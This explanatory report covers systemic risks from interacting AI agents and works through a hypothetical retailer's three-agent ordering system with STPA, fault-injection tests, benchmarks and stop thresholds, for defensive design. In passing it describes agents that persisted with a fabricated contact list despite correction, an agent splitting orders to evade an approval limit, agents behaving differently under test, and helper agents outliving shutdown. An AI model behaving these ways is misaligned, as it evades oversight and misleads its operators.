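The taxonomy draws on experiments and real cases, including the 2010 flash crash, but this evidence can't show which risk factor causes the most harm. The factors also overlap. The detergent surplus, for example, involves both an information asymmetry and a feedback loop, so an organisation shouldn't score the seven factors separately and add them up.

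### From household batteries to a blackout

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, uses scenarios to look for harms that reach a large part of society. It first introduces Agentology, a graphical language with two types of diagram that show how patterns of behaviour arise among agents. People and organisations count as agents too, so a diagram of Design C could include the shoppers through whom the detergent loop runs.

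To build their taxonomy, they first used an existing classification of emergent behaviour to identify the types that can cause systemic risk, then collected examples from the literature. Next they wrote two scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about social welfare. They gave each risk a name and an abstract description, which makes it easier to recognise in another field, and finally sorted the risks into groups.

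The welfare scenario concerns implicit social scoring. The grid scenario has four patterns: herding among trading agents, collusion without an explicit agreement, chaotic markets, and communication that emerges between the agents. In an invented example of how herding could cause a blackout, 100,000 homes each have a battery and an agent that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive.

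1. Strong winds at night lower the price, and every agent receives the new price at once.
2. Each battery begins to charge at 5 kilowatts. Together they add 500 megawatts of demand within a minute.
3. The extra demand pushes the price up, so the agents switch from buying to selling. The batteries now supply 500 megawatts, a swing of 1,000 megawatts.
4. The grid operator has reserves for a sudden change of only 700 megawatts. Protective equipment disconnects part of the network to prevent damage.
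5. The disconnection overloads neighbouring lines, which also switch off, and the blackout spreads across the region.

The danger comes from 100,000 households' agents following this rule at the same time, since one agent alone would cause no trouble. Giving each agent a random delay could reduce the danger. If the agents started charging at different times over half an hour, demand would rise by about 17 megawatts a minute instead of 500 megawatts at once.

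The scenario describes a possible route to harm and a point where it could be interrupted, but it isn't evidence that a blackout is likely. Detail makes a scenario more convincing, even though each added condition makes that exact sequence of events less likely. If steps 1 to 5 each had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 3 per cent chance. Real grid operators might also limit how quickly batteries can switch.

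### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus turns concerns like these into advice on ten principles for managing agents. One is multi-agent stability, which means that a system can withstand failures caused by interactions between agents. The advice divides the work:

- Developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share context. They should also work out how errors could spread and build up, which components could fail together, and where feedback loops could form.
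- Deployers should stay within the developers' limits when they set up the system, and test the agents together even if each has passed its own tests.
- Developers and deployers share responsibility for controls that cover the whole system, and for tests across separate deployments that use the same models, tools or infrastructure.

A retailer that built Design C itself would have both roles. If it bought the agents from three vendors, the vendors might not know about one another, and the retailer would have to ask each one what its agent assumes about the other agents.

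The Consensus gives examples that are more specific than the principle, including caps on how much damage one fault can cause and limits on how far agents can pass work along and how many agents can run at once. But the principle doesn't specify how long a joint test should last or what result would be good enough.

Tests across deployments are harder to arrange. Two competing retailers may use the same pricing model and react to each other's prices, but neither can test that interaction without the other's cooperation, and both have commercial reasons to keep their settings secret. The Consensus acknowledges that multi-agent practices are less mature than some of its other principles and still need research.

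### How independent are these sources?

The four sources agree that interactions between agents deserve separate attention, but their views are not independent. Darius and colleagues call Hammond and colleagues' work the closest to their own and generalise many of its risks, while adding new ones. The Singapore Consensus cites Hammond and colleagues under three of its ten principles. The Delphi study's definition of multi-agent risks uses much of the same vocabulary, including conflict, collusion and selection pressures, so experts were partly rating a category that earlier writers had shaped.

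These documents also share contributors. Alan Chan is the second author of Hammond and colleagues' report and contributed to the Consensus. At least eight of the Delphi study's named authors also worked on the Consensus, including Stephen Casper, one of its lead writers. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and the contributors may well be right, but their agreement across several documents is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers.

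The Consensus also describes regulators as converging on the risks of interacting agents, citing IMDA's framework for companies as one example. IMDA sat on the Consensus's steering committee and helped coordinate its writing, so neither document gives much independent support to the other.

The Delphi ratings are more independent in the first round than in the last, because by the last round every expert had read the others' answers. Experts may agree in the last round because a good argument persuaded them or because they moved towards the majority.

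Incidents are a better check on the mechanisms than taxonomies or surveys. AWS's engineers traced their outage to two programs that interfered with each other, which supports the claim that parts that work individually can fail in combination. It doesn't support the survey's probabilities, which nobody can check until more of the five-year period has passed. Even in 2030, one outcome for each risk will provide little evidence about whether 5 or 10 per cent was the better estimate.

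## How an organisation can assess its own system

A retailer that has to decide about Design C this month, before the experts' forecasts can be checked, can still find out how its agents affect each other, how much they could spend before anyone stopped them, and what they do when one of them reads a wrong number. This is usually enough to choose between designs, although it won't produce a reliable probability of failure. The retailer's figures below are invented.

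### Mapping the agents and their surroundings

The map should include everything that can change what an agent does. For Design C, that means the three agents, their shared memory, and what each agent may read and change. The pricing agent can change any price, the forecasting agent can change only forecasts, and the ordering agent can spend up to $2,000 an hour. All three use one vendor's model and read the same stock and sales records, so a fault in the model or the records could affect all three agents.

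The assessor then traces the effects of each action until they no longer matter or lead back to an agent. A price cut affects shoppers, then the forecast, then the next delivery, and then the pricing agent again, so the assessor adds the detergent loop to the map. If the pricing agent also reads a competitor's prices, there may be another loop through the competitor's software.

IMDA recommends a similar security exercise called taint tracing, which tracks how untrusted data could move through a system. It works equally well for accidental errors, such as a mistyped stock count.

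Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that a system built to deal with human customers or suppliers grows when one of them starts using an agent. A supplier's sales agent might offer a discount on larger orders just as the retailer's forecast is rising, and the retailer could neither test that agent nor switch it off. The two sides may also use the same word differently. If the retailer orders 400 units, meaning single bottles, and the supplier's "unit" is a case of 12, the retailer will receive 4,800 bottles.

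Agents in a swarm choose whom to contact, so the retailer should compare the map with a week of message logs. It may also find an agent in the logs that nobody put on the map. IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents within an organisation "agent sprawl".

### A one-page record

Assessors may disagree about whether Design C's complexity is medium or high under the published criteria, but they can check facts like these:

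| Fact | Where to find it | Design C |
|---|---|---|
| Time between decisions | Logs | 1 hour |
| Time before an order changes the stock | Delivery records | 3 days, or 72 decisions |
| Time allowed to cancel an order | Supplier's terms | 4 hours |
| Time to stop all three agents | A drill | 25 minutes |
| Longest period with nobody watching | Staff rota | 14 hours, from 6 p.m. to 8 a.m. |
| Most the system can spend in an hour | Permission settings | $2,000 |

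The retailer can use these facts to estimate the cost of a bad night. If the ordering agent spends its limit every hour from 7 p.m. to 8 a.m., it places 14 orders worth $28,000. Staff arrive at 8 a.m., notice the problem at once and stop the agents by 8.25. The supplier will still cancel the last four orders, but the retailer has to pay $20,000 for the other ten.

The cancellation period matters because the retailer can reverse a price cut by itself but needs the supplier's agreement to reverse an order. The drill matters because stopping an agent may not stop everything it started. Reid and colleagues describe helper agents that keep running after the agent that created them has shut down, and an order already in a queue could likewise be sent after the agent that placed it has stopped.

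### STPA in four steps

The record shows how much damage is possible but not how it might happen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on Leveson's account of accidents, is a four-step method for finding ways a decision could be unsafe even if every part works.

1. Define the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The retailer wants to avoid paying for stock it can't sell and running out of essentials. The dangerous conditions are holding more than eight weeks of full-price sales, counting stock on order, and holding less than two days' supply of an essential product.
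2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information each controller receives. The ordering agent controls orders, and it receives a stock figure and a forecast. The buying manager controls the ordering agent but sees only a weekly report, so 168 hourly decisions could pass between reports.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each decision a controller can make, the analysts consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.
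4. Work out how each unsafe action could happen, and set a requirement that would prevent it.

The third step gives these results for the decision to place an order:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act when it should | The agent orders no nappies because the record still includes stolen stock |
| The controller acts when it shouldn't | The agent orders more detergent because a discount has raised sales |
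| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent reorders rice before staff have recorded that morning's delivery |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | A standing weekly order for detergent continues after the discount ends |

In the fourth step, the analysts trace the detergent order to a forecast that didn't separate discounted sales from ordinary ones. They then require every forecast to show how much of the recent demand came from discounts. The stolen nappies need a different remedy, such as regular shelf counts. If the analysts had considered only surpluses, they would have missed the nappy shortage, which a strict limit on orders could have made worse.

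The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend STPA because security risks in agentic systems often come from interactions rather than isolated flaws, so analysing each component separately is not enough. They also recommend two related methods: STPA-Sec, which extends STPA to security, and CAST, which is used to investigate the causes of an incident. They note that logs can be enormous and repetitive, and that logs from one part rarely show what the whole system is doing.

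STPA takes time. If Design C's agents can make seven kinds of decision between them, the third step involves 28 questions. Asking each one in four situations, such as a discount or a late delivery, makes 112. A company with ten systems of this size would have 1,120 questions, not counting questions about how the systems affect each other. The retailer could start with the ordering agent, because it is the only one that spends money.

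The analysis can also miss hazards if the analysts' description of the system is incomplete or inaccurate. If they leave shoppers out of the control structure, they will probably miss the detergent loop. Language-model agents are harder to describe accurately because the assumptions they act on depend partly on their most recent input text, which can change every hour. STPA doesn't estimate how often an unsafe action will happen, so the retailer still needs tests.

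### Six ways for agents to fail together

Reid and colleagues offer a list of failures to test for in their 2025 report, written for organisations that control all their own agents:

| Failure mode | Meaning | Possible example in Design C |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's error becomes another's input | A misread stock figure leads to a wrong order |
| Communication failure | Agents misunderstand each other or leave something out | A message that detergent is selling fast omits the discount |
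| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share a blind spot | All three agents overlook a public holiday |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors | The ordering agent drops a correct objection because the other two agree |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent wrongly assumes what others know or will do | The ordering agent assumes that the price will stay the same |
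| Mixed motives | Agents pursue targets that conflict | One agent clears stock while another rebuilds it |

The detergent surplus fits at least the last two rows, so the list is more useful for suggesting tests than for classifying failures. Reid and colleagues don't claim the list is complete.

They also suggest a test for the fifth failure. Before each action, every agent writes one sentence predicting what the others will do, and the assessor compares the predictions with what happens. If the ordering agent keeps predicting a steady price while the pricing agent cuts it, the assessor has found a wrong assumption before it leads to excess stock. But asking for predictions may make the agents more careful, so the retailer should also run the test without asking for them.

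### Making a test informative

A test is valid if it measures what the assessor wants to know and supports the decision that depends on it. Reid and colleagues distinguish five aspects of validity:

- Content validity concerns coverage. A test of Design C that includes no discounts can't reveal the detergent loop.
- Criterion validity concerns whether the result predicts a real outcome. The retailer could check whether products that pile up in the simulation also pile up in the shop.
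- Construct validity concerns whether the measure reflects the thing of interest. Counting messages in which agents agree is a poor measure of coordination, because they may all agree on a bad order.
- External validity concerns whether the result carries over to other settings, such as a larger shop or the week before Christmas.
- Consequential validity concerns what happens if people rely on a test that turns out to be wrong. A misleading test matters more if the retailer uses it to justify removing a spending limit.

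No single method does well on all five, so Reid and colleagues combine several. Simulation lets the retailer watch weeks of interaction without buying any stock. Logs help explain the result, although an agent's account of its reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, covers events that ordinary runs would rarely produce. The testers should be independent of the team that has to meet the launch date, or have some other incentive to find problems. The retailer also needs a baseline, such as one agent doing the whole job, to tell whether using several agents is worth the risks.

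Testing should move from simple simulations to a realistic, sealed-off copy of the system, then a small pilot, and finally full use with monitoring. Each stage checks the results of the one before. If the simulation predicted steady stock but stock swings widely in the pilot, the retailer should find out why before expanding. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, took this approach when it introduced two AI coding assistants in October 2025. According to IMDA, it began with its own employees and lower-risk systems, and did not let the assistants connect to outside tools through MCP, a common protocol.

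A pilot can look safer than full use because people watch it more closely. If a retailer's buyer corrects ten of the agents' orders a day during the pilot, the retailer should count those corrections as evidence of what the agents would have done alone.

### A false stock figure

In an example from IMDA, an invented inventory figure could lead later agents to order too much or too little. The retailer can introduce this error deliberately. Suppose it has 400 boxes of detergent, sells ten a day at full price and pays $5 a box.

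1. The testers build a copy of Design C with the same model, instructions, permissions and shared memory. Simulated shoppers and a simulated supplier replace the real ones. The shoppers must stock up during discounts and buy less afterwards, or the test can't reproduce the loop.
2. They run the copy for 28 simulated days with correct records.
3. They run it again from the same starting point, but at 9 a.m. on the third day the stock record shows 40 boxes instead of 400. The correct figure returns an hour later.
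4. They repeat this pair of runs 60 times, because the agents may respond differently each time. They also compare the correct runs with each other to see how much the results vary without any false figure.

The testers leave the false figure in place for only an hour to see whether its effects outlast it. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report describes such a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

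In the retailer's test, the first effect will probably be an order for the 360 boxes that seem to be missing. When they arrive three days later, they add to the real stock, the pricing agent finds a surplus, and the detergent loop begins. Comparing the orders with those in the matching run without the error shows whether the loop's gain is low enough for the disturbance to fade.

The testers should record five results:

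- How far the error spread, including to other products.
- How much extra money the system committed, divided by the value of the original error. The error here is worth 360 × $5, or $1,800, so $5,400 of extra orders would give an amplification factor of 3.
- How long orders took to return to the level in the correct run.
- How long a buyer, using the ordinary screens, took to trace the problem to the false figure.
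- How often shelves were empty, since a system that ordered nothing would never create a surplus.

Averages can hide the runs that matter most. If the system orders an extra $1,800 of detergent in 51 of 60 runs and an extra $9,000 in the other nine, the average excess is $2,880. That is only 1.6 times $1,800, but the excess in those nine runs is five times $1,800.

The retailer should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. It might require that the boxes in stock and on order never exceed eight weeks of full-price sales, or 560 boxes, and that a buyer find the cause within four hours, while the supplier will still cancel the order. Design C would fail the first requirement as soon as it ordered the 360 boxes, because the total would then be 760.

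A program that blocks any order taking the total above 560 boxes won't catch this error if it reads the same stock record as the agents. It will calculate 40 + 360 = 400 and approve the order, even though it doesn't use the agents' model. A better check would take the previous stock figure, subtract sales, add deliveries and compare the result with the current record. It would detect an unexplained drop of 360 boxes in an hour, in a shop that sells ten a day, and hold the order until someone had investigated.

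The testers can then vary the error, for example by making the stock look too high, placing the false figure in the shared memory, or delaying a message between agents. Each version shows whether the system stops a different kind of fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it.

### Why a clean result can mislead

A failure may be too rare to appear in a simulation. If Design C had a 5 per cent chance of a serious surplus in any month, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 60 simulated months. Ruling out a 1-in-1,000 failure with similar confidence would take about 3,000 runs, or about 6 million agent decisions at 2,016 per run. Deliberately introducing faults lets an organisation study rare events with fewer runs, but it doesn't show how often those faults occur.

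Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the differences between a simulation and real use. If 3 of 60 ordinary runs failed and the retailer chose a factor of 4, it would plan for a 20 per cent failure rate. The choice of factor is a judgement, and the method doesn't work when no runs fail, because any factor multiplied by zero is zero. In that case, the retailer could start from 5 per cent, because 60 runs without a failure aren't enough to confidently rule out a rate that high.

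Unrealistic settings are another problem. The simulated shoppers may be more patient than real ones, or the simulated supplier may never deliver late. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing agent evaluations, and that these evaluations only partly capture real conditions. The retailer can reword the agents' instructions without changing their meaning and check whether the results change.

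The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during tests, partly because designers optimise them to do well on important tests. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

An organisation can look for this effect by telling some copies of an agent that they are in a test and others that they are in live use, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their decisions. A difference would be a warning, but finding none wouldn't rule out the effect, because an agent may not believe what the testers tell it. The retailer should also check whether agents in the pilot question odd stock figures as often as they did in the simulation. Test awareness probably matters less for the detergent loop than for deliberate misconduct, since the loop can occur without any agent misbehaving.

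### What safety benchmarks cover

A vendor may offer benchmark scores as evidence that its agents are safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 benchmarks published up to March 2026. Nine focused mainly on multi-agent risks, including collusion, leaks of private information and attacks by a compromised agent. All nine used isolated test environments with a limited set of tools, and none tested how failures cascade between agents in live deployments. None of the 40 was designed mainly to measure reliability, including whether errors build up over many steps.

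Some of these benchmarks are still useful for choosing what to monitor. In AgentLeak, which tests whether groups of agents reveal private information, checking only the final outputs missed 41.7 per cent of the violations. The retailer should therefore record messages between agents as well as the orders they place.

Benchmarks can also rank the same models differently for safety. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured how similar the rankings were, on a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Some disagreement was to be expected because the benchmarks measured different things, such as obeying harmful requests and resisting hidden instructions. None of the four focused on interactions between agents. Benchmark scores may help the retailer reject a weak model, but they are of very little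 use for predicting whether three copies of a good one will overstock detergent.

Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measured safety without measuring useful work, so an agent that refused every task could score well on them. This is why the false-stock test also counts empty shelves.

### Choosing what to change

The retailer should first ask whether it needs agents for all three jobs. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues advise against using an autonomous agent where a fixed workflow would do. A written rule could probably set most discounts, as it does in Design A. This would make prices easier to predict, but the loop through shoppers would remain.

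The retailer can break that loop by removing the effect of discounts from the forecast, or slow it by ordering once a day instead of every hour. For loops between agents, a limit on the number of rounds may be enough. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company in IMDA's case studies, has an agent that revises its answers to security questionnaires after automatic feedback. If an answer still falls short after three rounds, the software ends the attempt.

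A spending limit helps even if the retailer has misunderstood the cause of a surplus. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that also appears in IMDA's case studies, has a payroll agent that can't pay out more than the total the human resources director sets before each monthly run. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks any the agent isn't authorised to take.

In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues' 2025 report, one of a retailer's agents tries to keep shelves full while another tries to save cash. The second agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer should apply the limit to total spending as well as to each order. It should also enforce the limit in software instead of writing it into an agent's instructions, because, as Li and colleagues point out, an agent can lose a safety instruction when it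 summarises a long history to save space.

Design C is worth deploying only if its extra profit outweighs its extra losses. Suppose its hourly ordering earns the shop $300 a week more than Design B would, and unwanted stock sells for half its cost. A bad night that leaves the retailer with $20,000 of unwanted stock then costs $10,000, or about 33 weeks of the extra profit. Such nights would have to happen less than once every 33 weeks on average, and the retailer's tests can't establish such a low rate with much confidence. If a $3,000 limit on each night's orders cut the loss to $1,500, the retailer would break even with one bad night every five weeks, provided the limit didn't leave shelves empty.

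On these figures, the retailer should not deploy Design C as it stands. It could pilot a version with daily orders, discount-adjusted forecasts, an independent stock check and a spending limit, starting with 20 products in one shop. That version would be close to Design B, and daily ordering would remove much of the reason for choosing a swarm. Unless the pilot showed a clear benefit from letting the agents message each other freely, Design B would be the better choice.

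### Deciding when to stop

The retailer should set stop thresholds before the pilot, because they will be harder to agree on once the system is making money. Software should apply the urgent ones automatically, as with circuit breakers in financial markets.

| Warning sign | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and orders for one product | More than eight weeks of full-price sales | Block new orders for that product |
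| A discount and a larger order for the same product | Both within seven days | Hold the order for a buyer |
| Total orders overnight | $3,000 | Block further orders until morning |
| Unexplained change in a stock record | More than two days' sales in an hour | Hold orders until someone counts the stock |
| Essential products out of stock | More than 2 per cent | Switch to the fallback rule |
| Faulty orders that testers plant among those awaiting approval | The buyer misses more than one in ten | Send the buyer fewer orders, or add another buyer |

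The second sign is probably the most useful for the detergent loop because it appears before the warehouse fills up. It will cause some false alarms, since a shop may stock up for a planned promotion. The last sign measures whether human approval still works. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for reviewers and slowing or pausing the agents when the workload exceeds it.

Stopping the agents must also leave the shop in a safe state. The fallback rule could be to reorder the average weekly full-price sales, minus whatever is already in stock or on its way. Staff should practise switching to it.

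### Changes that call for a new assessment

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework added advice on managing changes so that small ones don't have outsized effects, especially in more complex systems. The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much retesting it needs. For example, changing "full-price sales" to "sales" in the forecasting agent's instructions could restart the detergent loop.

The retailer should reassess the whole system, not only the part that changed, after any of these events:

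- The vendor updates the model, or someone changes an agent's instructions, tools or permissions. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report treats an agent with new wording or a new tool as effectively a different agent.
- Someone adds an agent or a link, or a supplier or many customers begin to use agents of their own.
- The retailer raises a spending limit, or extends the system to more shops or products.
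- Delivery times or shoppers' habits change.
- The system crosses a stop threshold, or stock in the shop behaves differently from stock in the simulation.

The fourth event is easy to miss because nobody has changed any software. If deliveries start to take six days instead of three, the largest share of a stock gap that a daily ordering agent can safely correct at each decision falls from about 45 to 24 per cent. An agent that corrects 30 per cent would become unstable even though its instructions are the same.

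Running all 60 pairs of tests after every edit would be expensive, so the retailer could run ten after a minor change and all 60 after a new model or link. It should also repeat the full assessment every few months and compare the results with those from launch, since minor changes can add up to a different system.
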